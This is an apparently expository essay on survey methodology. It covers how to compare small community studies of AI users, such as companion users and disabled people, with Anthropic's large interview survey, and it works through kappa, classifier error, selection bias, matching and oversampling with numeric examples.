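Suppose two coders read 100 answers and decide whether each one expresses a fear of becoming dependent on AI.

| | Second coder: yes | Second coder: no |
|---|---|---|
| **First coder: yes** | 10 | 5 |
| **First coder: no** | 5 | 80 |

The two coders agreed on 90 of the 100 answers, so observed agreement is 0.90. Each said yes to 15% of the answers. If they had done so at random, both would have said yes 0.15 × 0.15 = 2.25% of the time and both no 0.85 × 0.85 = 72.25% of the time, which makes chance agreement 0.745. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745), or about 0.61. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. If the second coder had said no to every answer, the two would still have agreed on 85 answers, but kappa would be 0.

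Anthropic's main report on the 80,508 interviews gives no agreement rates between Claude and human readers. The 2025 study does. Three raters each labelled 11 conversations, settled their differences, and then independently labelled a total of 100. Anthropic reports how often they agreed with Claude:

| What the raters and Claude judged | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Whether the user mainly wanted a piece of text produced | 93.9% |
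| Whether Claude pushed back against the user | 89.8% |
| What type of emotional conversation it was | 84.3% |

These are respectable rates, but Anthropic does not give kappas. If Claude pushed back in only one conversation in ten, a rater who always answered "no" would be right 90% of the time, so we can't judge the 89.8% rate without knowing how often Claude pushed back. The conversations also came from users who had agreed to share them, for instance by sending feedback or reporting a bug, and they were ordinary chats rather than interviews. The rates are some evidence that Claude can sort personal conversations sensibly, but we can't use them to judge the accuracy of individual figures, such as the one for overrestriction.

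Anthropic also tested whether the same study's codebook left anything out. Claude separately judged whether each of about 116,000 conversations was emotionally significant, and 86% of the significant ones fell into at least one of the codebook's six categories. The rest were often about medical information, dreams or poetry, which Anthropic had left out on purpose. Researchers could run this sort of check on any codebook. Here, though, Claude both judged significance and assigned the categories, so the check would have missed any kind of emotional conversation that Claude consistently fails to recognise.

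### How small errors inflate rare views

A classifier used to identify people who hold a view can miss some of them or flag people who don't hold it. *Sensitivity* is the share of people holding the view whom it flags, and *specificity* is the share of everyone else whom it does not flag. Suppose 2% of 10,000 people hold a view, and a classifier has 90% sensitivity and 97% specificity.

- Of the 200 people who hold the view, it flags 180.
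- Of the 9,800 who don't, it wrongly flags 3%, or 294.

The classifier flags 474 people in total, so the reported rate is 4.7%, more than double the true rate, and 62% of the flagged answers are wrong. Both problems are much smaller for a common view. If 25% of people held it, the same classifier would report 24.8%, and about 9% of the flagged answers would be wrong.

Researchers who know both error rates can correct the total. The reported rate is made up of correct flags and false ones:

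**reported rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)**

Solving for the true rate gives:

**true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)**

In the example, this is (0.0474 + 0.97 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.97 − 1), which is 0.02 again. For a rare view, the correction depends heavily on getting the specificity right. If researchers believed it was 96%, they would calculate a true rate of 0.9%, and if they believed it was 98%, they would get 3.1%. To estimate the specificity to within a percentage point either way, they would have to check about 1,100 answers from people who don't hold the view. Checking only 100 would leave a margin of over three points.

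A low reported rate limits how many false flags there can be. Anthropic found that 2% of respondents were concerned about geopolitics. With a specificity of 97%, false flags alone would have produced a figure of about 3%, so the classifier's specificity must have been higher. Even so, some of the 2% could have been flagged by mistake, as could some of the 3% who were worried about children and vulnerable groups or the 5% who raised bias and discrimination. Someone might well want to compare a small community with other users on these subjects.

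The problem gets much worse for very rare views. If only 80 people in the large survey held a view, the classifier in the example would flag 72 of them, along with about 2,400 people who don't hold it. A researcher would have to read all of these interviews to find the right ones, which would take a few weeks. That is well worth doing for someone who wants to understand the view, but the classifier's count would be useless as an estimate of how many people hold it.

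Correcting the total doesn't correct the individual labels. If the classifier makes more mistakes with some groups than others, such as people who write in a language it handles badly, researchers need a separate error rate for each group. A person could carefully read and label all 51 community interviews, but then the community and survey groups would differ in the kind of coder used as well as in their members.

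### 1,500 answers and a borrowed codebook

Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale coded 1,500 answers from PRISM, an existing dataset of responses from English-speaking crowdworkers. The answers averaged 40 words, and the paper describes the coding in enough detail to show what can go wrong.

One researcher read all the answers and freely labelled 400 of them to get a feel for them. The team then adapted an existing codebook, ValueCompass, which draws on a psychological theory of basic human values, to fit the answers. They added separate categories for AI that behaves like a human and AI that seeks a relationship with the user, because many people had brought these up. Each value mentioned got a 1 if the person wanted it, a −1 if they wanted the opposite, and a 0 if the answer was mixed or unclear.

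The researcher and an AI model each coded every answer, and a second person coded a tenth of them. On that tenth, the average kappa was 0.49 between the two people and 0.55 between human and AI. On the full dataset, it was 0.51 between human and AI. The team calls this moderate agreement. The similar scores suggest that the model was about as good a second coder as another person, although the researcher had seen the model's results before her own full round of coding, which may have increased their agreement.

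The two people disagreed mostly because each had a consistent but different idea of what certain categories meant, such as "helpful, friendship and love". The disagreements between the model and the human coder were more one-sided, because the model assigned categories more freely. Even so, nine of the ten most common values were the same in both codings. If a person codes the 51 interviews and a model codes the 80,508, the large group will seem to mention more of everything, though the ranking of values may be about right. One of the prompts may have encouraged the model to assign categories so freely. Its worked example attributes to a respondent the view that AI should not be "ambitious or too smart", which appears nowhere in the answer being coded.

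Truthfulness was the most common value, requested by 49% of people, followed by helpfulness and friendship at 23%. Most of those who wanted truthfulness simply used words such as "factual" or "accurate". Others asked for sources, expert opinion or unpopular views. Some wanted the model to present every side and let them decide, which suggests that they don't expect a single right answer. A smaller group cared about how a claim had been checked, for example by peer review. On a question about vaccines, someone who wants expert opinion and someone who wants unpopular views might hope for opposite answers, but the codebook puts both under truthfulness.

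The borrowed labels also cause problems. A reader who saw only the label "national security, family" would badly misunderstand what the 21% of respondents in that category wanted. Hardly any of the quotations are about national security. The category is defined as keeping people free from danger, and it included requests for age-appropriate content, pleas not to help terrorists, and five mentions of Asimov's laws of robotics.

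The codebook did record whether people were for or against what they mentioned. About 11% of respondents mentioned guardrails, the limits on what a model will say or do. Of these, 65% wanted them, 23% rejected them, and the rest were mixed. A single "guardrails" category would have grouped people who call them censorship with people who want more of them. Human-like behaviour was more divisive still. Of those who mentioned it, 57% were in favour and 33% were against.

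### What categories hide and what researchers add

Suppose someone with an AI companion says, "It was warm with me for weeks, and then one day it talked to me like a helpline." Under Anthropic's codebook, this might count as unreliability, as wellbeing and dependency, or as overrestriction, since the change probably came from a safety measure. None of these categories captures the complaint that something familiar changed without warning. If the community doesn't help write the codebook, there may be no category for what its members mean, which is a form of what philosophers call hermeneutical injustice.

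Broad categories of hope have the same drawback. Of the people whose main hope was personal transformation, Anthropic found that 24% wanted a thinking partner, 21% wanted support with mental health, 8% wanted support with physical health, and 5% wanted a romantic connection. Someone who wants to lose weight is therefore in the same category as someone who wants a romantic relationship with a chatbot. In the 2025 study, Anthropic warned that "coaching" ranged from career advice to philosophy, and that nobody could design the right safety measures without knowing which kind people meant.

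Community researchers run the opposite risk of reading their own concerns into what people say. FLARE Collective suggests that Anthropic's respondents who want personal transformation and those who want life management "may be the same people at different points in the same relationship" with AI. This is possible, but people who want help managing their lives may want nothing more. Anthropic's table can't support FLARE's suggestion, because Anthropic interviewed each person once and listed them under only one hope.

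Large surveys leave room for interpretation as well. Anthropic summarises its nine hopes by saying that roughly a third are about "making room for life", which combines life management, time freedom and financial independence. One could just as sensibly group financial independence with entrepreneurship, since both are ways of making money. "Making room for life" would then fall to about a quarter, only slightly ahead of personal growth, and Anthropic's most striking theme would stand out much less.

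It can also be hard to tell whether a phrase came from the respondents or from the analysis. According to Anthropic, many people without concerns regarded AI as just a tool and likened it to the internet or electricity. Its main report doesn't show how many people made that comparison, or whether it is partly the writer's shorthand for more varied answers. The commentary *What do you want from AI?* reports that 81,000 people said roughly the same thing: "I need help, and you are what is available." The quoted sentence is the commentator's own, and it doesn't fit the results well, since the most common hope, doing better work, accounted for less than a fifth of respondents. A report can prevent such confusion by using quotation marks only for respondents' words and stating how many people said something similar.

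Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale briefly describe the main coder's background. She is a Latin American woman from an upper-class family, had never coded open answers before, and says she distrusts claims that values are universal. This may matter because the paper's main conclusion is that apparently shared values hide disagreement. The quotations support that conclusion well, but a coder with the opposite inclination might have stressed that almost everyone who asked for truthfulness would object to an invented citation.

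### Sorting both groups with both codebooks

The best way to find out whether the sorting created a difference between the 51 and the 80,508 is to sort both sets of answers again, using both codebooks:

1. The community researchers write a codebook from their own interviews before looking at Anthropic's categories.
2. Someone who won't be coding mixes the 51 interviews with a few hundred drawn at random from the large survey, and removes anything that shows which study they came from.
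3. A coder from the community, a coder from outside it and an AI classifier each sort all the interviews, once with each codebook. All of them follow the same rule about how many categories a person can have.
4. The researchers calculate kappa for every category and compare the results for the two groups.
5. They publish the answers that the coders disagreed about, paraphrased where a quotation could identify someone, along with each coder's reasons.

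If the community's answers differ from the others under both codebooks and with every coder, the sorting is unlikely to be the cause. If the community's codebook has a category for sudden changes of manner, and the coders also find many such complaints among ordinary Claude users, Anthropic's categories hid a common problem. If only the community's coder finds them, she may be reading them into the answers, or she may understand something the others don't. Seeing her reasons alongside the answers would help readers judge which.

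Coders cannot always be kept blind to which study an answer came from. If a person mentions her AI husband, they can probably tell which study she was in, even from a carefully edited transcript. The procedure also cannot undo the effect of asking the two groups different questions.

Outside researchers would also need access to the interviews. Anthropic released transcripts from its earlier test with 1,250 workers, so anyone can try a second codebook on those. It has run a pilot in which three outside institutions used their own questions to study ordinary Claude conversations. The institutions saw only descriptions of groups of conversations and the number in each group. A similar arrangement might let a community apply its codebook to all 80,508 interviews without compromising anyone's privacy. But to protect users, the system drops any group below a minimum size, so a need that only a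 few people mentioned could be missing from the results.

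## How can the two sets of results be put side by side?

On the day Anthropic's report came out in March 2026, FLARE Collective compared the report's percentages with those from its own January survey. FLARE had only 60 respondents, so counts are easier to judge than percentages. Of these, 57 (95%) wanted less censorship and fewer guardrails, 53 wanted more continuity and memory, and 50 said that changes to a model, its guardrails or a company's policies had significantly harmed their wellbeing. FLARE does not explain in its article how it found these people, and it describes only a few of its questions.

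### Testing FLARE's conclusions

FLARE concludes that frustration with restrictions is widespread and not limited to people with AI companions. Anthropic's survey supports the claim that the complaint exists outside that group. About 9,400 of its respondents raised it, and even if they included all of the roughly 550 who wanted a romantic connection, those 550 would make up only 6%. But people may be complaining about different things. Anthropic's category covers any blocking of legitimate uses, so it would include both a programmer who can't get help testing a network's security and someone whose companion broke off an intimate conversation.

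FLARE adds that the companionship community "bears a disproportionate share of its impact". Testing that claim requires the same measure of impact for this community and the group it is compared with. Anthropic recorded whether people mentioned restrictions, not how badly restrictions had affected them, so the claim is untested.

The evidence does support a more modest claim, that restrictions have hurt some people with companions. FLARE reports that 65% reacted both physically and emotionally when guardrails interrupted an intimate moment, with reactions such as chest tightness and shame. *Negotiating Relationships with ChatGPT* (2026) provides evidence from outside the group. It draws on a survey of 43 people from AI companion communities, 13 interviews, and more than 41,000 posts and comments from a Reddit forum. It found that platform changes such as new guardrails felt more disruptive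 than other outside influences on these relationships. The community is fairly small, so some of the same people may have taken part in both studies, but the paper's evidence does not depend on FLARE's survey.

FLARE argues that because both surveys independently found a worry about flattery, it is "a real and consistent user need, not a niche preference". Anthropic's figure of 10.8%, or about 8,700 people, shows that many Claude users have this worry. FLARE's own evidence adds less than it seems to. FLARE asked respondents to choose between performance and presence in a companion, and 78% chose presence. But FLARE defined presence as attention and attunement as well as the freedom to push back, so someone could choose it without wanting to hear any disagreement. The written comments are better evidence. Some respondents called performance "a compliant mask", which shows that at least some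 people with companions dislike flattery, though the 78% doesn't show how many.

FLARE also describes the tension between benefit and risk as "the most common experience" among people who use AI in this way. Anthropic's figures suggest otherwise. In its interviews, 16% mentioned emotional support as a benefit, 12% mentioned emotional dependence as a harm, and 22% mentioned at least one. About 6% therefore mentioned both (16 + 12 − 22), or 38% of the people who valued emotional support. Anthropic reports that this is about three times what one would expect if the two were unrelated, but it is still a minority. More people may have felt the tension without mentioning it.

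In its weakest step, FLARE combines the 13.7% who wanted personal transformation, the 13.5% who wanted life management and the 6% who had received emotional support, and treats them all as people whose relationship with AI is personal and ongoing. The 6% comes from a different question, so some of the people in it are probably already in the other two groups. Wanting help with schedules also doesn't imply a personal relationship with AI.

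### A worked comparison

Better data would not remove every difficulty. In the following invented example, researchers ask 51 community members Anthropic's open questions and sort the answers in the same way as Anthropic. A concern that 11.7% of the 80,508 raised comes up in 20 of the 51 interviews, or 39.2%. The difference is 27.5 percentage points. For two random samples with shares p₁ and p₂ and sizes n₁ and n₂, the 95% margin of error on a difference is:

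**margin = 1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) / n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂) / n₂)**

Here the margin is 13.4 points, so the true difference could be anywhere from about 14 to 41 points. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from the small size of the community sample. Its 51 people contribute 0.0047 to the sum under the square root, while Anthropic's 80,508 contribute 0.0000013. If Anthropic had interviewed only 1,000 people, the margin would have been 13.5 points. Interviewing another 51 community members would reduce the margin to 9.5 points.

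If the community were like the other users, about six of the 51 people would have raised the concern, but 20 did. Chance alone would almost never produce a difference that large, though selection could.

The amount of selection needed to explain the gap is easiest to calculate with *odds*, the number of people with the concern divided by the number without it. The odds are 20/31, or 0.645, in the community study and 0.117/0.883, or 0.1325, in the large survey, so the community's odds are 4.9 times as high. If people with the concern are twice as likely as others to take part in a study, the odds in the sample double. For selection alone to produce the whole gap, people with the concern would therefore have to be 4.9 times as likely as others to join the community study.

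| How likely people with the concern were to join the community study, compared with other members | True share of the community with the concern | Remaining gap in points |
|---|---|---|
| Equally likely | 39% | 27.5 |
| 1.5 times as likely | 30% | 18 |
| 2 times | 24% | 13 |
| 3 times | 18% | 6 |
| 4.9 times | 12% | 0 |

Random error makes the result even more fragile. Once it is included, a ratio of about 2.6 would be enough to make the data compatible with no difference.

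The table assumes that the large survey is right. Suppose people who think AI is too restricted were half as likely as other users to accept Anthropic's invitation, perhaps because many had moved to another company's model. About 21% of all users would then hold this view, and a ratio of 2.4 in the community study would be enough to produce the gap.

Whether 4.9 is plausible depends on recruitment. An advocacy group's invitation headed "Has an AI ever shut you out?" might well attract people with the concern at five times the rate of others. But if a charity sent every member a neutral invitation to talk about AI and half accepted, selection among its members could not explain the whole gap. The 51 participants would come from 102 members, and at least 20 of those 102, or about 20%, would have the concern even if nobody who refused did. Recording how many people refused therefore helps readers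 judge the comparison, even if those people's views are unknown.

By the same calculation, the odds among FLARE's respondents are 57 to 3, or 19, which is 143 times those in Anthropic's survey. Selection alone can't plausibly explain that, but FLARE's respondents were asked about guardrails directly, while Anthropic's had to bring the subject up themselves. If half of ordinary users said they wanted fewer guardrails when asked directly, those users would have to be 19 times as likely as the rest to answer FLARE's survey for selection to explain its result. If 80% said so, a ratio of less than five would be enough. Nobody has asked ordinary users the question in FLARE's words, so the surveys can't settle whether people with companions object more than other users do.

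### Comparing the community with similar users

Part of a gap may come from something else the community's members have in common. *Matching* means comparing them with people in the large survey who resemble them in other ways.

Suppose that 34 of the 51 people in the invented study are software developers. In the large survey, 30% of respondents are developers, and 20% of those developers raise the concern, compared with about 8% of everyone else. If a group with two developers for every non-developer were otherwise like other Claude users, we would expect 16% of its members to raise the concern. Matching on occupation therefore reduces the gap from 27.5 points to about 23.

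Matching respondents by occupation makes sense because Anthropic found that those whose jobs were more exposed to AI worried more about losing them. But researchers can match only on characteristics that both studies recorded. The December interviews have no reliable information on age or disability, so researchers could not compare blind people in their sixties with sighted people of the same age.

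Researchers would also need access to individual interviews, or to someone at Anthropic willing to do the matching. Under a privacy notice covering interviews completed after 23 March 2026, Anthropic may share participants' data with selected outside researchers, subject to the choices participants make during the session. Anthropic may also combine participants' answers with aggregated summaries of how they use Claude. Researchers might then be able to match people on how heavily they use Claude, which could matter more than their age.

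A matched comparison can be wrong if the groups differ in ways nobody recorded. Pauketat and colleagues found this with two samples of Americans, whose views on AI still differed after weighting.

Matching also requires researchers to know who in the large survey belongs to the community, which depends on how they define it. For example, Rainie and Husser (2026), in *The Rise of AI Companions*, counted people as companion users if they used AI for emotional or social purposes. Their Elon University survey put 27% of American adults who use the internet in this group, and 66% of those who use chatbots daily. By that definition, Anthropic's respondents probably include many companion users, so comparing "the community" with "Claude users" would partly compare the community with itself. FLARE's 60 respondents, of whom 55 described a companion as emotional support, are a much narrower group.

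In a commentary on the Elon survey, Shimabukuro (2026) calls this a much wider question than whether someone has an AI companion. But he points out that people may understate how they use AI. He cites Stanford research on users of Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters. Fewer than 12% of the users named companionship as their main reason for using the app, but more than 80% of the conversations users donated involved seeking emotional or social support. Researchers would therefore get a very different comparison group if they identified companion users by asking them than if they read the conversations.

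### Giving both groups the same questions

Comparison is simpler when one team recruits both groups and asks them the same questions. In the survey behind the American Foundation for the Blind's *Privacy Concerns*, 75% of disabled participants and 69% of nondisabled participants preferred a human to a chatbot when tech support involved sensitive information such as an account number. Most of the preference therefore has little to do with disability. Without the figure for nondisabled participants, the 75% might look like evidence that disabled people are especially wary of AI.

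The groups differed a lot on other questions. According to the American Foundation for the Blind, 32% of disabled participants used AI at work to describe images and other visual material, compared with 13% of nondisabled participants. The figures for captions were 25% and 14%. But 56% of participants said AI had made their jobs easier, with no major difference between the groups. A study of disabled workers alone could have reported their answers accurately, but readers couldn't have told which answers were unusual.

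A community sample of 51 people is large enough to detect only some of these differences. If it were compared with a very large group, the 19-point gap on visual descriptions would exceed the margin of error of about 13 points, but the six-point gap on sensitive information would fall within a margin of about 12. Researchers would need more than 400 people in each of two equal groups to distinguish a six-point gap from chance.

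*She's Like a Person but Better* (2025) applies the same approach to users of different products. The researchers surveyed 202 heavy users of ChatGPT or Replika, an app marketed mainly for companionship, and interviewed 30. ChatGPT users mostly used it for productivity and Replika users for social and emotional purposes, but the researchers also found dynamics that mixed the two. Someone who studied only Replika users could easily have thought the mixing was unique to companion apps. The comparison may not apply to people who use either app only occasionally, though, because all the participants were heavy users.

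Asking both groups the same questions doesn't remove or reveal differences caused by how they were recruited. If a charity recruits the disabled participants and a market research company recruits the others, the two groups may differ in how much they trust institutions or how comfortable they are online.

### Including more of the community in a large survey

Researchers can also *oversample* a community, which means selecting its members at a higher rate than everyone else. Suppose 1% of adults use a screen reader. A random survey of 5,000 adults would include about 50 of them, with a margin of error of 14 points for that group. If researchers selected screen reader users at ten times the normal rate, they would have about 500 and a margin of 4.4 points. In the overall results, each would count a tenth as much as other respondents, so the group would not distort the figures. Researchers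 at the University of Michigan used this approach to study AI attitudes among gender minorities and disabled people.

Anthropic applied a similar idea to places in its Public Record. It aimed for about 1,000 people in most states and 500 in the least populous ones, so Wyoming had far more respondents than its share of the population. This made it possible to report results for every state, though Wyoming's margin of error was still 9.1 points. It also made the national figure less precise, with a margin of 0.6 points instead of the 0.43 that a simple random sample of the same size would have had. Oversampling and other weighting reduced the effective national sample by about half. That was a reasonable trade-off, since 0.6 points is precise enough for almost any purpose. These margins are calculated as if the sample were random, although it came from an online panel.

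Oversampling users of a technology is harder than oversampling states, because few lists record who uses a screen reader or has an AI companion. Researchers usually have to *screen*, or ask many people a few short questions to find the ones they want. To get 1,000 companion users, Rainie and Husser had the polling firm YouGov interview 4,268 people. If only 1% of adults had qualified, YouGov would have had to screen about 100,000. A narrower definition, closer to FLARE's, would have been much more expensive.

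The Elon survey found a community within a large sample, but it doesn't allow a comparison between companion users and other AI users, because the 3,031 people who didn't qualify answered only the screening questions. Shimabukuro criticises the survey for not also asking general AI users its main questions. Answers from even a few hundred of them would have shown whether companion users trust AI's advice more than other users do, or are more likely to tell it things they wouldn't tell other people.

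An oversample can include only people the survey is able to reach. Someone who hides her AI companion from her family might also answer no to the screening question, especially if her husband is in the room. A blind person may abandon a web form that his screen reader can't handle. A small study with recruiters people trust can reach both, but it cannot estimate how many others like them there are.

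### Modelling small groups

Sometimes a large survey includes only a few members of a community, and researchers can't afford to find more. *Multilevel regression with poststratification* combines their answers with those of similar people:

1. Researchers build a statistical model that predicts an answer from people's characteristics, such as age, education, region and disability. When a group has few members, the model relies more on what similar groups said.
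2. They use the model to predict the answer for each combination of characteristics, such as blind graduates in their thirties in the north of the country.
3. They add up the predictions, weighting each combination by the number of such people in the population, which they take from a census or another reliable source.

A simplified version of the first step shows how the model treats a small group. It averages the group's own result with the prediction based on similar people, and the weight on the group's own result is:

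**weight = V / (V + p(1 − p) / n)**

The combined estimate is a weighted average of the group's own result and the model's prediction. The weight on the group's result is V divided by the sum of V and the result's sampling variance, where V is the variance of the true shares across groups after taking their other characteristics into account. Suppose that 39.2% of the 51 people raise the concern, the model predicts 15% for people like them, and groups typically differ from such predictions by 8 points, so V is 0.08², or 0.0064. The weight is then 0.58, and the combined estimate is about 29%. With five people instead of 51, it would be about 18%, and with 500, about 38%.

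Across many groups, this usually gives smaller errors than taking each group's own result, but it does so by pulling the estimates for unusual groups towards the rest. If 39% of this community really had the concern, the estimate of 29% would understate how much the community differs from others, and that possible difference is the reason for studying it. A model can reduce the problem if it includes characteristics that explain why the group differs, but researchers first have to know what those characteristics are, perhaps from interviewing the 51 members.

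Researchers also need reliable totals, but no census counts people with AI companions. Rainie and Husser therefore weighted all 4,031 people in their matched sample to resemble American adults in age, gender, race, education and 2024 vote before picking out the companion users. This meant they did not have to assume the makeup of the companion users, 54% of whom turned out to be men. Like any weighting, this would not help if companion users were more likely than other people of the same age and education to join an online panel.

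Researchers can't simply add the 51 interviews from a community study to Anthropic's data and use this approach. That would mean assuming that, among members with the same recorded characteristics, chance determined who took part. If a gatekeeper had chosen them for their opinions, the estimate would still reflect the gatekeeper's choices but would look much more scientific.

### Letting one study prepare the next

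In a *sequential design*, researchers do either the small study or the large one first, then use its results to plan the other. The two studies can address different questions.

Suppose several people with AI companions tell interviewers that a model's manner changed overnight, and that this upset them more than any refusal. The researchers could add two questions to the next large survey: "Has an AI model you use often ever changed how it talks to you without warning?" and "How did that affect you?" If they also asked whether people had an AI companion, they could compare those who did with everyone else. In a survey the size of Anthropic's, even a community that made up 1% of respondents would be about 800 people. The comparison would not use the small study's participants, so the way they were recruited could not bias the percentages.

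Communities can also help write the questions. A working group of 19 disability organisations helped shape the questions for the American Foundation for the Blind's *The AI Quagmire* (2026). Nineteen organisations are likely to notice more omissions than one, though their staff may not share the priorities of disabled people who don't belong to any such organisation.

Researchers can also start with the large study. After its interviews, Anthropic planned a study of whether Claude improves people's wellbeing over time, and wrote that the interviews had pointed it towards new questions. It could also use a small study to explain its findings. For example, people who were not working were twice as likely as others to talk about emotional support or dependence on AI. Thirty long interviews might show whether this is because they are lonely, ill or short of money for therapy.

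A sequential design takes longer, and whoever runs the large survey has to give up some space in the questionnaire. Nobody will write a question about a problem that none of the 51 people mentioned, so the large survey should still have at least one open question.

### Laying out the findings by theme

When the studies are already finished, researchers can use a *joint display*. This is a table that sets out the findings of two studies theme by theme and states whether they agree, whether one adds something, or whether they conflict. For FLARE and Anthropic, part of one might look like this:

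| Theme | Anthropic, 80,508 people | FLARE, 60 people | How they relate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrictions | 11.7% raised them unprompted | 57 wanted fewer guardrails | Agree that the complaint exists; the shares are not comparable |
| Flattery | 10.8% raised it unprompted | Some called performance "a compliant mask" | Agree that the complaint exists |
| Continuity and memory | Not among the 13 main concerns | 53 wanted more | FLARE adds a need |
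| Relying on AI for company | Some described isolation, and one lost a friend | FLARE presents it as an informed choice | Conflict |

Averaging the two studies would have hidden the conflict in the last row, which is why it helps to write conflicts down. The person who lost a friend had talked to Claude instead of the friend when the friendship was under strain, and called this "a stupid choice". FLARE describes its respondents as people who know what can go wrong and "stay anyway". Both accounts may be accurate, because people who gave up a companion after it harmed them are unlikely to be among FLARE's 60 respondents. Researchers could look into this by interviewing such people.

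Pooling the counts would also be a mistake. Adding FLARE's 57 people to Anthropic's 9,400 would raise the share who object to restrictions only from 11.70% to 11.76%, so the community's result would no longer be visible. Averaging the two percentages gives 53%, which doesn't describe any population.

Researchers should be careful with the "agree" label, because a theme as broad as "people care about control" would fit almost any two studies of AI. The themes may also not line up. Bo and colleagues interviewed and surveyed researchers for the same project, but the themes from their open interviews did not always correspond to what the survey measured, which limited direct comparison. When this happens, it is more honest to leave a cell in the joint display empty than to force a match.

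Agreement between the studies means more when the same pattern appears within each one than when their percentages are similar. In the 80,508 interviews, educators were especially likely to have seen AI weaken someone's thinking. In the Public Record, they were among the occupations most worried about cognitive dependency, second only to people in arts and design. Although the samples and question formats were quite different, each study compared educators with other people who had answered the same questions. Anthropic therefore had better reason to compare these findings than it would have had to compare the 16.3% who raised cognitive atrophy in the interviews with the 56% who worried about dependency in the Public Record.

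## Have small community studies of AI found what large surveys missed?

Transgender participants in a University of Michigan study of augmented reality, which overlays digital images on a view of the real world, kept expressing distrust of AI. "We didn't even ask them about AI, but it just kept coming up," says Oliver Haimson, who studies technology and marginalised communities, in The Advocate's *Can queer and trans folks trust AI?* His team then ran a national survey to see how different groups of Americans viewed AI.

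### More negative, and more positive

The survey covered 742 people. A University of Michigan press release, *Marginalized Americans are highly skeptical of artificial intelligence* (2025), calls it nationally representative. Haimson (2025) explains more precisely in *Transgender, nonbinary and disabled people more likely to view AI negatively* that it combined a nationally representative sample with an oversample of trans, nonbinary, disabled and racial minority participants. The questions covered participants' overall opinion of AI, how much they thought it would benefit them at work and elsewhere, and their plans to use it.

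Nonbinary people had the most negative attitudes. Trans people were more negative than cisgender people, women more than men, and disabled people more than nondisabled people, especially if they were neurodivergent or had a mental health condition. But Black participants viewed AI more positively than white participants did, while many multiracial participants had reservations. An average for "marginalised people" would have mixed these opposing results, as would a community study that put Black, trans and disabled people into one group of 51.

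A general survey could have found some of this. *From tools to thieves* (2025) asked people to describe AI with metaphors and found that women trusted it less than men, and that participants of colour trusted it more than white participants. The result for nonbinary people would be harder to find in a general survey. If they make up 1% of adults, an ordinary random sample of 742 would include about seven of them, with a margin of error of 37 points for that group. Anthropic's 80,508 respondents might well include hundreds of nonbinary people, but the published interviews contain no question about gender.

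The result for Black participants also depends on what researchers ask. *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025) cites an earlier survey in which Black respondents tended to be more concerned than white ones that AI would increase discrimination based on health risks. Brookings' *Beyond the blank slate*, a study of Black women's trust in AI, links negative views to experience of harm from technology, such as discriminatory hiring algorithms. Someone can be hopeful about AI in general and still not want an insurer to use it on her. Haimson warns that his result doesn't mean AI is working well for Black communities. He suggests the result may reflect a pragmatic or hopeful openness to technology, which interviews could explore.

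Interviews might also reveal a problem with the survey's questions. *I Don't Trust it, but I Use it* (2026) reports on seven focus groups with 20 disabled people. Many were sceptical of generative AI but kept using it out of necessity. The Michigan survey's questions about attitudes included whether people expected to use AI, so a sceptic who needs it might appear more positive than she is.

### Barriers for disabled people

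The American Foundation for the Blind surveyed 1,070 disabled and 665 nondisabled American AI users between July and October 2025. People could answer online, by phone or in American Sign Language. Although the study was large, it focused on one community and had a comparison group, so it gives a good idea of what a survey of mostly nondisabled people would miss. The percentages for captions and image descriptions below are approximate, calculated from the numbers of users.

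| What people reported | Disabled | Nondisabled |
|---|---|---|
| An accessibility barrier while learning to use AI | 10% | 4% |
| Other trouble with an automated job test or interview | 15.4% | 4.9% |
| A harmful mistake in AI captions | 16% | 6% |
| A harmful mistake in AI image descriptions | 19% | 9% |
| A healthcare denial in the past two years | 27.7% | 10.8% |

The figures for job tests come from only 197 people. Of these, 21 disabled people and three nondisabled people reported other trouble. If five nondisabled people had reported it instead of three, the gap could have been due to chance. Some of the tests also didn't use AI.

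The participants' accounts are stronger evidence. In the American Foundation for the Blind's *Harms of AI in Various Contexts*, one blind or low-vision person describes an English test that warned against having other applications open, so they turned off their screen reader and hired a friend to click the buttons. Another applicant had to film their face from several angles but could not hold a phone or turn their head to the right. Nondisabled applicants are very unlikely to meet these barriers. A general survey that asked only whether people had trouble would have found a small percentage who did, but not why.

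The figures for healthcare are harder to interpret. Of those who reported a denial, 47% of disabled and 35% of nondisabled participants suspected AI was involved, or about 13% of all disabled participants and 4% of all nondisabled ones. But disabled people probably seek treatment more often, which gives insurers more opportunities to refuse it. The foundation also acknowledges that it can't tell which decisions involved AI.

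Experiences also differed by type of disability. Among people who had ridden in a self-driving car, 65% of disabled and 75% of nondisabled riders said the experience was fully accessible, a difference that chance could explain. But only 49% of the 35 blind and low-vision riders called it fully accessible, compared with 75% of sighted riders. The blind and low-vision riders had trouble finding the car, for example, or getting out somewhere safe. A sample of 35 was enough to detect this gap, which was hard to see in the overall figure for disabled riders.

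People who depend on a technology don't always notice its mistakes. Disabled users were more likely than nondisabled users to call AI image descriptions "mostly accurate" (56.3% compared with 46.4%), although they were about twice as likely to describe a harmful mistake. They were less satisfied than nondisabled users with captions. The foundation attributes this difference to disabled people being able to detect errors in captions more easily than errors in image descriptions. This is plausible, since a blind person can't compare a description with the picture. In an earlier study by the foundation, a panel of 32 experts on AI and disability predicted that image descriptions could contain mistakes that users would not notice. One participant noticed the mistake when an AI told them to chew four tablets of a medicine that came in a tube, but a wrong dose might have sounded reasonable.

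The survey probably understates how often AI excludes disabled people, because everyone in it used AI at least occasionally, 84% had a job, and 40% had a master's degree or doctorate. It also found many similarities between disabled and nondisabled participants, which a general survey could have reported just as well. Workers in both groups used AI for writing, research and note-taking at about the same rates, and 8.8% of disabled and 7.2% of nondisabled participants had tried it for psychotherapy.

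### Rules from 44 people

Community studies can also produce rules for how an AI model should behave. *STELA* (Bergman, Marchal and colleagues, 2024) describes an early attempt by Google DeepMind. Between December 2022 and March 2023, the researchers held eight online focus groups with 44 Americans: 12 women, 12 Southeast Asian people, 11 African Americans and nine Latino people.

1. Experts on hateful speech suggested themes, and the team used a language model to generate conversations between a user and a chatbot that might be inappropriate.
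2. Participants rated six to nine conversations, discussed them with a moderator for 90 minutes, and rated them again.
3. Two researchers turned the comments into rules. For example, a complaint that an answer seemed "judgmental and mean" became a rule against being rude or judgemental.
4. Outside experts checked that the rules reflected what participants had said.

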